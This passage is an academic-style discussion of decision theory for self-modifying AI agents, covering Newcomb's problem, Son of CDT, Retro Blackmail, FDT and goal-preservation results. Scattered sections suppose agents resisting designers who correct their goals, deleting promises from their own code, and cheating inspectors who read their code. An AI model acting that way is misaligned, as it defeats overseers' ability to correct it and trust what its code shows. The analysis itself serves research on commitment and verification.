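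Philosophers usually discuss this idea in connection with causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Anything the act cannot affect, such as a prediction somebody has already made, counts as fixed.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test of CDT is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast this choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box.

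| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, and the agent's choice cannot change which column it is in, so CDT recommends taking both. Agents who follow this advice usually leave with $1,000, while those who take one box usually leave with $1 million. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of the theory respond that this unusual problem rewards irrationality.

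Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that 57 years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus, and defends taking both boxes. He also argues that people could set up the problem without any fantastic elements, because the predictor need not be nearly perfect. With the sums above, one-boxers do better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

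Anyone who reads an agent's code and responds to what the agent will do is a predictor of this kind. A also followed CDT when it reasoned about the swap in the four-step game, because it treated B's response as already fixed.

### Rewriting before the reading

Suppose the agent knows a predictor is going to read its code, and can rewrite itself first. The rewriting causally affects what the predictor reads. If the agent leaves its code alone, the predictor will expect it to take both boxes, and it will get $1,000. If it rewrites itself to take one box, it will get $1,000,000. CDT therefore recommends the rewriting. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who thinks taking both boxes is clearly right, calls it uncontroversial that an agent should commit itself to one box before the prediction if it can.

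*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives figures for a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. A CDT agent takes both boxes even if it can see the million. The predictor usually foresees this, so the agent expects only $11,000. If it can bind itself beforehand to take one box whenever it sees the million, it expects $990,010, about $979,000 more.

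Defenders of CDT see no contradiction here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box when the time comes. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) claimed more broadly that some disasters that seem to discredit decision theory only show how useful it is to be able to bind oneself.

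Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, recounts a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is a loss of 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting the one in front of her looks better than declining it. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the outset to stop after the hundredth piece, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

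Meacham rejects this defence, partly because an agent with an extra ability faces a different decision problem, so its success there does not resolve the original problem. He also describes a case in which binding does not help a CDT agent. If the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, nothing the agent does can affect it. The agent therefore sees no reason to bind itself to taking one box, so it takes both and gets $1,000.

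### A rewriting at seven o'clock

An agent can run into the same trouble if somebody reads its code an hour too early. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article on a reference site, imagines an agent that starts out following CDT and gains the power to rewrite itself at seven in the morning. Suppose it will face Newcomb's problem at nine. What it writes for that occasion depends on when the predictor reads its code:

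| Predictor reads the code at | Can the rewriting affect what the predictor reads? | Choice the agent writes for nine o'clock | Likely payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Yes | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Six | No | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The early predictor has enough information to predict the agent's choice, because the six o'clock code determines how the agent will rewrite itself at seven. A good enough predictor can work out the rewrite and the choice that follows from it. The two cases differ only in how the agent calculates at seven.

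Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that a predictor who read its code at six has filled the opaque box. CDT treats p as fixed. If the agent writes "take one box" for this case, it expects $1,000,000p. If it writes "take both", it expects $1,000 more whatever p is, so it adds an exception for predictors who read its code before seven. A reliable early predictor will have foreseen the exception and left the box empty.

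*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an agent that can rewrite itself at time 1 and is copied at time 2. Each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other at time 4. At time 1, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends rewriting to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If the agent misses that chance, CDT recommends no change at time 3, because each copy now treats the other's choice as independent of its own, and both defect. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but by time 3 it can no longer causally affect what the other copy does.

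### The dispute over the exception

Contributors to an online forum disagreed about whether a CDT agent would write the exception. One pointed out that at seven the agent is choosing between two algorithms, not between boxes. The first always takes one box, and the second is the same except that it adds the exception for early predictions. This contributor saw no motive for adding it, even by CDT's standards, because a predictor who read the code at 6:59 would know that the agent was about to become a one-boxer.

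The other contributor replied that a CDT agent cannot use this argument. At seven, it calculates that the clause will bring in an extra $1,000 and cannot change what is in the box. If it gave weight to the predictor having foreseen its rewriting, it would not be following CDT, and would have taken one box without rewriting itself.

The reply is right if the agent can write any program it likes. The first contributor later traced the disagreement to a different assumption, that the old algorithm does not dictate the new one's decisions in detail. Suppose the agent can only stay as it is or become a plain one-boxer, and assigns probability r to the predictor having read its code before seven. By its own calculation, becoming a one-boxer loses $1,000 if the predictor read the code before seven and gains $999,000 otherwise, so it will change if r is below 99.9 per cent. A predictor who read the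 code at 6:59 would foresee this and fill the box, so an agent that cannot write exceptions into its new program ends up with more money than one that can.

In a separate discussion, a commenter suggested that a CDT agent building a successor would leave out the exception, because a successor without it would gain more resources. The commenter then conceded that this assumed the predictor would revise its prediction once the successor existed. If the predictor does so, its new prediction comes after the rewriting, so the exception does not apply.

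### Son of CDT

Decision theorists who favour taking one box call the resulting agent Son of CDT. It chooses as though its decision also settled any prediction of its behaviour based on a reading taken after the rewriting, but it follows ordinary CDT in treating predictions based on earlier readings as fixed. A contributor to the discussion *can you control the past* wrote that the agent's weakness is that it "continues to neglect correlations that existed prior to self-modification".

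Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that any further agents the rewritten agent builds will keep the same dividing moment. This follows from Soares and Fallenstein's account of the rewriting, in which CDT at a time t recommends becoming an agent that will always choose what would have looked best from the causal standpoint of t. Suppose the seven o'clock agent builds a successor at half past eight that uses half past eight as its dividing moment. This successor would take both boxes against a predictor who had read the code at eight. The predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty, which is the loss the seven o'clock rewriting was meant to prevent.

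The agent does not need a list of the problems it will face, because one general rule about when the reading took place covers them all. The description assumes, however, that other parties care only about what the agent does, not how it chooses. If somebody paid a large enough reward to agents that chose options in alphabetical order, CDT would recommend becoming such an agent.

### Retro Blackmail

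In Newcomb's problem, the exception costs the agent a prize. Soares and Fallenstein show that it can also expose the agent to extortion. Their example involves a wealthy AI system and an honest researcher who is very good at predicting what such systems will do. The researcher has a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once it is deployed, only a $100 million payment from the agent can stop it. The researcher will deploy it only once confident that the agent will pay.

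If the researcher were about to steal the agent's current code, a CDT agent could protect itself by first rewriting itself to refuse all such demands. The researcher would read the new code and not release the virus. In the Retro Blackmail problem, however, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent knows this and can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides what to do, and the researcher takes this opportunity into account.

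The best outcome for the agent would be to have original code that leads it to become a refuser. The researcher would work this out from the code and would not attack. A CDT agent reasons its way to a different result:

1. The researcher's prediction depends on what the original code would do. Nothing the agent does now can change that code, so the agent treats the probability of an attack as fixed at some value d.
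2. If the agent turns itself into a refuser, it expects to lose 150d million dollars. If it stays as it is, it will pay when attacked, and expects to lose 100d million.
3. Staying as it is saves 50d million, so the agent does not rewrite itself.
4. The researcher works through the original code, finds the same reasoning there, becomes confident of payment and deploys the virus.
5. The agent can now pay $100 million or lose $150 million, so it pays.

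Son of CDT also pays. The original code always predates the rewriting, so the researcher's prediction falls under the exception. This holds even if the agent rewrites itself before the researcher obtains the code, as long as the researcher obtains the original version. A CDT agent therefore cannot avoid paying by rewriting itself, even if it does so as soon as it is created.

The agent may even pay to stay vulnerable. Suppose somebody is about to install a patch that would make it refuse, and the agent is certain that the instance the researcher is reasoning about would avoid the patch. The agent would give up $49 million to avoid the patch too, because $49 million plus $100 million is still less than $150 million. If its original code led it to accept the patch, it would lose nothing, because the researcher would foresee the refusal.

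One reader objected that simulating an agent's earlier self is cheating. The reply was that the blackmailer does not force the agent to leave itself unprotected. CDT recommends repairs for many of its own weaknesses, but it calculates that leaving itself unprotected is not a weakness, so the agent rejects a repair that would have worked.

A defender of CDT can still say that the agent acts rationally in bad circumstances, like someone who takes both boxes after the predictor has left one empty. Even if that is right, the agent loses $100 million despite being able to rewrite itself.

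The threat depends on how much the original code reveals. The researcher gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so even a researcher indifferent to risk would need to be more than 60 per cent sure of payment. If the agent has since learned much from sources the researcher cannot see, reading its original code may not make the researcher that confident.

### Which version the other party read

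Self-rewriting commits a CDT agent only towards parties who base their expectations on the rewritten code. Suppose B reads A's code at six, A rewrites itself at seven, and C reads the new code at eight. A then plays a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each. The rewritten code will cooperate with C, if C's cooperation depends on what C read, but it will defect against B. If B understood the original code well enough, B will expect this and defect too.

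B can solve the problem by reading the code again. In an ordinary deal, A would want to send the new version, because with the payoffs used earlier both would get 2 instead of 1. In blackmail, by contrast, the researcher does better not to look. If the researcher were certain to read the agent's latest code before deciding whether to attack, rewriting it could affect that decision, and CDT would recommend that the agent become a refuser. A rewrite the researcher never sees can't affect the decision, much as Schelling's buyer gains nothing from a bet the seller doesn't know about.

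Old copies of an agent's code can endanger the agent long after it stops running them. A party that relies on the code has to know which version it read and whether the agent could have rewritten itself since.

### Undoing the rewriting

An agent that can rewrite itself can also remove a commitment. Arbital gives an example in which a CDT agent, before the predictor arrives, pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot it if it takes the second box. Once the prediction is fixed, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen the whole sequence and left the opaque box empty.

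A commitment in code has the same weakness if the agent can still edit the code. Suppose that at seven the agent adds a single instruction, "take one box at nine", and continues to follow CDT in everything else. The predictor reads the code at eight. At half past eight the agent considers deleting the instruction. The instruction covers only the choice of boxes, so the agent decides by CDT whether to delete it, and deleting it gains $1,000. A predictor who understood the code would have foreseen the deletion at eight and left the box empty, so the agent would have gained nothing by rewriting itself.

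An agent that rewrites itself can also give up the power to make further changes. Philosophers often include this in the definition of binding. Meacham describes it as the ability to commit oneself *irrevocably* to a future plan. Schwarz says that an agent that binds itself turns its future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a decision of its own. A program would have to make its own commitment irrevocable. It might delete its editing routines, but it could still restore them from a backup, or build another agent and hand over control. If only outside hardware can prevent this, the agent is relying on the kind of lock that self-binding was supposed to replace.

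The rewriting can also remove the agent's incentive to change back. Son of CDT uses its new rule for all its decisions, including those about its own code. At half past eight, it reasons that the eight o'clock predictor would have foreseen the deletion, so deleting would cost it the million. It can still edit itself, but it has no reason to undo its commitment to anyone who read its code after seven, and it never had a commitment to anyone who read it earlier.

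### Rewriting early and forbidding further change

A defender of self-binding can answer both difficulties by proposing that the agent rewrite itself as early as possible and include a clause against further change. The clause would forbid the agent to edit the commitment, edit the clause itself, or hand control to a successor that lacks them. The clause need not be perfect, since the other party can accept some risk of a swap (up to one half in the earlier example).

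Rewriting itself early helps the agent because fewer readings of its code then fall under the exception. If the agent rewrites itself at five instead of seven, a predictor who reads its code at six sees the new version. But the agent has to exist before it can rewrite itself, so there is always an original version, and the blackmailer in Retro Blackmail needs only that. The clause can make matters worse, because a CDT agent that forbids all further change also locks in its willingness to pay anyone who holds the original code.

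Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), treat the need to rewrite oneself as evidence against CDT. Under CDT, an agent should abandon the theory for future dilemmas but keep it for any that have already begun. They credit CDT with letting an agent detect the theory's flaws, but think a correct theory of rational choice would endorse its own use. Under their alternative, functional decision theory, the agent would refuse the blackmailer without any rewriting. Defenders of CDT can reply, as they do about Newcomb's problem, that what it is rational to become and what it is rational to do are separate questions.

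A developer can write the commitment into the agent's first code, so that a predictor has no earlier version to read. The commitment would then come from the developer rather than from the agent's rewriting of itself. A clause against self-modification would not stop the developer from changing the code later.

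## The view that a reflectively stable agent needs no lock

A CDT agent that rewrites itself must do so before anyone reads its code, and it remains exposed to anyone who holds an earlier version. Some decision theorists would rather start with an agent that doesn't want to change. If A could freely replace its program and defect, but left the program alone because it saw nothing to gain, B could rely on the code without a chip, a deposit or a third party.

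### Stability and consistency

An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when free to rewrite itself or build a successor, it would produce only agents like itself in that respect. A common example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If somebody offers to turn it into a machine that makes staples, it predicts that fewer paperclips would exist as a result and declines.

Reflective consistency is weaker because it requires only that the agent would approve of a successor like itself, and the agent may approve of other kinds too. For example, a satisficer accepts any plan whose expected value is above a fixed threshold, here 10. If building another satisficer has an expected value of 12, and building a maximiser, which always takes the best plan available, has an expected value of 40, the satisficer approves of both. B can learn from the agent's code that it could remain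 a satisficer, but not whether it will.

CDT is not even consistent once predictors are involved, since a CDT agent with the chance to rewrite itself becomes Son of CDT.

An agent can be stable in its goals, its decision rule (the method that turns goals and beliefs into choices) or a particular commitment without being stable in all three. A paperclip maker that follows CDT will drop CDT if a predictor is about to read its code, but it will still want paperclips. An agent that never changes its decision rule may still abandon a promise when the rule favors doing so. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) likewise sorts self-modification by how deep the change goes, down to the criterion the system uses to evaluate changes. B cares about the commitment, so stable goals or a stable rule help B only if they lead A to keep it.

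### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard test case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the *Functional Decision Theory* version, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

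The order of events matches the four-step game. The driver reads the traveller's disposition, and the traveller acts later, when the driver can no longer respond. Once in the city, a CDT traveller would lose $1,000 by paying and gain nothing, so it keeps the money. It can foresee this in the desert, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves without it.

A traveller who would not pay has a 99 per cent chance of being left behind and losing $1,000,000, for an expected loss of $990,000. One who would pay loses $1,000 in the 99 per cent of cases where the driver reads it correctly and $1,000,000 in the rest, for an expected loss of $10,990. A CDT traveller able to rewrite itself before the driver reads it would therefore make itself into one that pays. A reflectively stable traveller would not need to rewrite itself, and would pay at the cash machine even though it could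 still change its own code.

### Constrained maximisers and resolute choosers

Philosophers defended agents of this kind well before anyone applied the idea to software. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what serves it best at the moment of choice. A constrained maximiser cooperates with agents it believes share its disposition, if it expects to benefit, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier argued that a rational agent would choose the constrained disposition, and that acting on a rationally chosen disposition is itself rational.

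A constrained maximiser's success depends on how well people can read one another. Suppose pairs from a population play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used so far. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate when they meet, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one passes for constrained and exploits it. All other meetings end in mutual defection, which gives each player 1. The expected payoff is then 1 + rp − (1 − r)e for a constrained maximiser and 1 + 2re for a straightforward one, so the constrained disposition does better if p/e is greater than 1 + 1/r. Recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times as likely if only a tenth is. Reading source code should raise p and lower e, so Gauthier's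 argument is probably stronger for programs than for people.

Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), described a resolute chooser, who adopts the plan that is best overall and carries it out even when another act would look better if considered afresh. He contrasted this with a sophisticated chooser, who doesn't adopt a plan he foresees abandoning. A sophisticated hitchhiker stays in the desert because he foresees that he wouldn't pay the driver once rescued, while a resolute one gets the ride and pays. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, distinguishes two kinds of argument for resoluteness. Arguments of the first kind support not reconsidering a decision once it is made. In the second kind, ways of deliberating are evaluated before acts, and the conclusion is that it is rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating even against one's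 present preferences.

Gauthier later proposed a narrower test in his 1994 article *Assure and Threaten*. An agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker should therefore pay, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than dying in the desert. An agent whose threat has failed should not carry it out, because doing so would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat.

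The power to settle a whole plan in advance can also be a disadvantage. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021), changes Newcomb's problem so that the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. The agent may also let a coin decide, and the predictor cannot foresee the result. The agent must then bet on whether the prediction matched the number of boxes it took. Betting on a match wins $25 or loses $75, and betting against a match wins $75 or loses $25.

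Under the version of CDT that Schwarz considers, an agent choosing one step at a time takes one box, bets that the prediction was right and gets $125. An agent that settles both steps at once cannot stick to that plan, because with the box full it would get $175 by taking both and betting against the predictor. It can rationally settle only on tossing the coin and betting against the predictor, which averages $75. The predictor offers worse options to agents that can bind themselves, so they would do better if they couldn't. Such cases are unusual, as Schwarz says, but they show that resoluteness is not always worth having.

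### The toxin puzzle

In the hitchhiker case, the question of rationality is hard to separate from the feeling that one should repay a person who saved one's life. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) removes that complication. *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (Spohn 2012) uses a version in which a scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, it intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few miserable hours but no lasting harm. A scanner checks the agent's intention, and payment depends only on the scan. By noon the scan is over, so the agent has no reason left to drink. It knows this in advance, so it seems unable to form the intention at all.

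Some agents are supposed to keep their promises without a lock, but a general objection is that they no longer have a reason to comply once they have received the benefit.

Spohn, a causal decision theorist who spent decades defending two-boxing, answers that the usual causal diagram leaves out the decision itself. If the agent decides only at noon, its decision cannot affect the scan, and it should not drink. But the scientist asked for a decision before midnight. A decision made then causes both the scan result and the drinking, so under CDT the agent should decide to drink, because doing so gains $10,000 in exchange for a few bad hours. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon the agent empties the glass "without wasting any further thought".

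Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way and concludes that a causal decision theorist should take one box. This is harder to defend if the agent first hears of the problem when it is standing in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

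Critics reply that an earlier decision is only advice, which the later self can ignore. A program could store its decision and look it up instead of deliberating again, but it could also delete the stored decision, just as it could delete the instruction to take one box at nine. It would have to refuse to edit itself as well as refuse to reconsider, and B would have to find out whether A's program refuses both.

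### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to make a refusal to reconsider unnecessary, because an FDT agent should reach the same answer however often it reconsiders.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision procedure as a mathematical function that several physical systems can compute. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Likewise, an agent and a predictor's accurate model of it compute the same function. When the agent considers what would happen if it chose differently, it should therefore suppose that the function had a different output everywhere, including in the predictor's model.

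Let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, P its beliefs and G its map of which things depend on which. The expression do(X = a) means setting X to a and updating only what depends on X. The two theories then choose the act a that maximises these quantities:

CDT: E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

When evaluating an option, a CDT agent supposes a change in its physical act, while an FDT agent supposes a change in the output of its decision procedure. A CDT agent also takes what it has observed as given and asks what to do next. An FDT agent asks what its procedure should output given that observation as input, and it allows that a different output might have kept it from ever making the observation.

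At the cash machine, the FDT traveller has observed that it is in the city. It considers what its procedure might output given this observation, and the driver's reading depends on the same output. If the output is "keep the money", the driver probably left the traveller in the desert, and its expected loss is $990,000. If the output is "pay", its expected loss is $10,990. The traveller would have calculated the same figures before the lift, so its arrival gives it no new reason to default.

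The traveller would not benefit from rewriting itself to keep the money either, because a driver who could foresee the default could also foresee the rewriting.

### The blackmail letter

Blackmail is a harder test, because the agent has already lost something by the time it decides. Yudkowsky and Soares use a simpler relative of Retro Blackmail, also from Soares and Fallenstein. A program will publish information, costing each party $1,000,000, unless the agent wires $1,000 within 24 hours. As before, the blackmailer goes ahead only if he predicts that the agent will pay. The agent then receives a letter saying that the program is running.

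A CDT agent pays, as it does in Retro Blackmail. The FDT agent refuses, because with a policy of paying it will receive such a letter and lose $1,000, whereas a perfect predictor will never send one if its policy is to refuse.

If the blackmailer has a 0.09 per cent chance of mistaking a refuser for a payer, refusing costs an expected $900. That is less than the $1,000 cost of paying, so the agent refuses even when it holds the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the chance of a mistake rises above 0.1 per cent, refusing costs more than paying and the agent pays. An FDT agent does whatever its policy calculation favours, so an inspector has to know the numbers that go into it.

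Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether an agent holding the blackmail letter would want to switch to CDT long enough to pay. It would not, because a procedure that paid this way would attract blackmailers. They conclude that FDT is "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems".

The claim's proponents have found no counterexample, but they have not proved that none exists. The claim also covers only fair problems, which they define informally as those where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in them and the agent's beliefs are accurate. If somebody scans agents and fines those that use FDT, the problem is unfair, and an FDT agent would have a reason to become something else. The proponents admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The penalty depends only on behaviour,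 but the FDT agent always incurs it, while others may escape.

### How well the other party must read

Suppose A and B are again in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and A follows FDT and can replace its code for free. With probability a, B correctly foresees whether A will keep the deal, and both defect if B refuses it. If A's procedure outputs "keep", A expects 2a + (1 − a), or 1 + a. If it outputs "swap", A expects 3(1 − a) + a, or 3 − 2a. Keeping the deal is better for A only if a is above 2/3, so an FDT agent has a reason to cheat an inspector who guesses right 60 per cent of the time. B's skill in reading A's code therefore affects what A does, as well as what B can infer.

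How the predictor reads the agent also matters. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) points out that a predictor need not model the agent's reasoning. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor goes by nationality. FDT would probably treat this as a mere correlation, because changing the output of the agent's procedure would not change where the agent comes from. The agent would then take both boxes. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, which undermines much of its original appeal. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on related theories, suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this conclusion.

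If B trusts A because of its manufacturer's reputation or because similar models have behaved well, B's trust may not depend on A's decision procedure in the way FDT requires. An FDT agent that knows this has no reason to keep the deal, unless cheating would leave it worse off later. B therefore has to read A's code or use a test whose result depends on what that code would decide.

It may also be unclear whether a reader's model of the agent counts as running the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer and omits it from negative ones. The calculator performs the same computation as an ordinary one if the foreigners use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, but a different computation if the sign has its usual meaning. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which computation it performs apart from how its symbols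 are interpreted. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for determining what depends on a procedure's output, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### Whether the policy still matters once the facts are known

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, while the right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, wrote in a note that she had predicted the agent would take the right box and had therefore put the bomb in the left. If she had predicted that the agent would take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. The agent is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

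FDT recommends the left box. An agent with that policy saves $100 and almost never finds a bomb. But this agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks it is absurd to burn for the sake of a policy. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of each option's outcome should take the best option.

In a reply posted below MacAskill's critique, Demski argues that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, including the predictor's error rate. Demski judges policies from before the prediction, and an agent who does the same will accept a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning in order to save $100. MacAskill instead judges the choice from the moment the agent sees the bomb.

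Anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs must also reject the unlocked promise. The hitchhiker at the cash machine is certain of both outcomes, and keeping the money is the better one. MacAskill, like the defenders of CDT, can still say that the hitchhiker should be disposed to pay, even though the act of paying is irrational. That may work for people, whose habits are hard to change, but a program that can edit itself would have a reason to delete the disposition once it reached the city.

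Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) makes a similar objection about blackmail. Suppose a single payment of $1 would save the agent from ruin, and nobody will ever blackmail it again. FDT tells it to refuse, because agents who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz answers that not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". A commenter replied that an FDT agent can never be in this position if the blackmailer predicts perfectly. Schwarz had in mind a blackmailer who is reliable but sometimes wrong, so some FDT agents will face ruin over $1. He grants that selfish FDT agents may do better on average over a lifetime, but he does not think this settles what an agent should do in its actual situation.

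In 2026, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* sketched a version of the theory meant to avoid both philosophers' objections and argued that predictors who respond to hypothetical choices turn decision theory into game theory. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, from the same year, recast the advice as cooperation with one's past self. One reader objected that this concedes too much because it lets an agent's earlier self force its later self to be irrational.

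An inspector does not need to settle this whole dispute. B wants to know whether A will keep its word, and an agent that follows FDT will do so in a suitable case, whether or not philosophers accept FDT. But if A comes to believe that Guaranteed Payoffs is correct, it may stop following FDT, so the dispute is relevant to whether an agent would remain stable after reflecting on its own principles.

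### Making the promise part of the agent's goals

Schwarz suggests that a designer could also make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it wants. If it is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, CDT recommends refusing. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cares as much about the other's payoff as its own, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other does. Likewise, an agent that sufficiently disliked breaking its word would pay the driver. It would need no unusual decision rule, but it would have to keep its goals despite being able to change them.

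Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system has a reason to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions pursue it. Hibbard (2012) showed mathematically in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under some common assumptions, an agent able to modify its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, will not choose to do so. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the argument holds and when it fails in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

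In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. An agent can leave itself unchanged by selecting the one it already has. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of evaluating the future:

| Agent | Judges future outcomes by | Predicts its future choices from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Its current or its future policy | Seeks to modify itself |
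| Ignorant | Its current goals | Its current policy | Does not care whether it modifies itself |
| Realistic | Its current goals | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful modifications |

The paper illustrates the difference with a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns the maximum score. A hedonistic agent types the command because its future self will then give every outcome that score. A realistic agent leaves the function alone because it sees that its future self would stop trying to win, which is bad by its present standard. An ignorant agent doesn't realize that the change would affect its play, so it might type the command and damage itself by accident.

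The main result for realistic agents is their Theorem 16. Let Q₁(h, b) be the value, by the agent's original goals, of taking action b after a history h. Let π₁ be its first policy, chosen to maximise this value, and π_t whatever policy it has adopted by time t. Then along the path the agent actually follows,

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

Later versions thus choose actions as good, by the original standard, as those the first version would have chosen. The proof goes one step at a time. Adopting a policy that would act worse after some possible observation lowers the agent's expected value now, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent avoids harmful modifications.

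### Why the theorem does not cover inspected code

The theorem assumes that the agent's utility and its beliefs about what it will observe depend on what has happened in the world, but not on how the agent has modified itself (Assumption 8). Two agents with the same history of acts and observations must therefore expect the same next observation, even if only one has rewritten itself. Everitt and colleagues consider this reasonable if the agent's internals are sealed off from its environment.

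The theorem's conclusion holds only where nobody responds to the agent's code. An opponent who reads the code violates this condition, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem at eight o'clock. Before that reading, a realistic agent could gain by adopting a policy of taking one box, even though at nine its original goals would rate taking both boxes $1,000 higher. The theorem would rule out this change if nobody responded to the code.

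After B has finished reading, A's changes can no longer affect what B does, so the assumption may hold for the rest of the game. This does not help B, because an agent that maximises its own payoff from this point on will defect. By the theorem, its later versions will choose equally well by the same standard, so they will defect too.

Everitt and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only histories the agent can reach under its policy, so a later version may act badly in situations that never arise. This is harmless for an agent on its own, but some commitments concern just such situations. A policy of refusing blackmail works by deterring blackmailers from sending a letter. If the agent never expects a letter, the theorem does not rule out its replacing "refuse" with "pay", and a blackmailer who reads the new code will send one.

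### How stable goals can undo a promise

Suppose a paperclip maker borrows a machine from a rival and promises in return to hand over enough wire for 100 paperclips. Once it has used the machine, keeping the promise would mean making 100 fewer paperclips. If the rival can't respond and nobody else will find out, a paperclip maker following CDT will delete the promise from its code. It does this because its goal is stable; if it had stopped wanting paperclips, it might have handed over the wire.

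Everitt and colleagues describe a similar effect with exploration. Designers often make a learning agent try apparently inferior actions now and then, so that it doesn't settle on a mistaken picture of the world. Because these experiments lower its expected score, a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop making them. A costly promise is exposed in the same way if it sits outside the agent's goals. (They also expect realistic agents to resist designers who want to correct their goals, which is one reason to be wary of stability.)

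Schwarz's remedy would make keeping the promise part of the agent's goals. If the paperclip maker minds breaking its word as much as losing 150 paperclips, it will hand over the wire, and it has no reason to remove the aversion, because a version without it would break promises. The aversion works like the replacement cost c in the four-step game, except that it comes from the agent itself. It has the same limit, since the agent would still break a promise if doing so gained it 200 paperclips.

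The wording of the goal also matters. If the goal penalises only breaking the agent's *own* word, the agent could hand its wire to a successor that never promised anything. Penalising any change to the agent's code would be safer for B, but the agent would then also refuse repairs and faster algorithms, which is why Everitt and colleagues avoid penalising self-modification.

### What an inspector would have to verify

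To rely on A without a lock, B must first establish that A has the stable rule or goal. A's statement that it follows FDT shows little, because a CDT agent that wants B's trust would say the same. Tests before the deal also show little, because a CDT agent would pay hypothetical drivers and refuse hypothetical blackmailers while B was watching. B needs to find the rule in the code and show that it governs A's decisions about editing itself and building successors, as well as its ordinary moves. Proving this for every later version raises further difficulties. Even with that proof, A's stability would not stop other people from changing its code.

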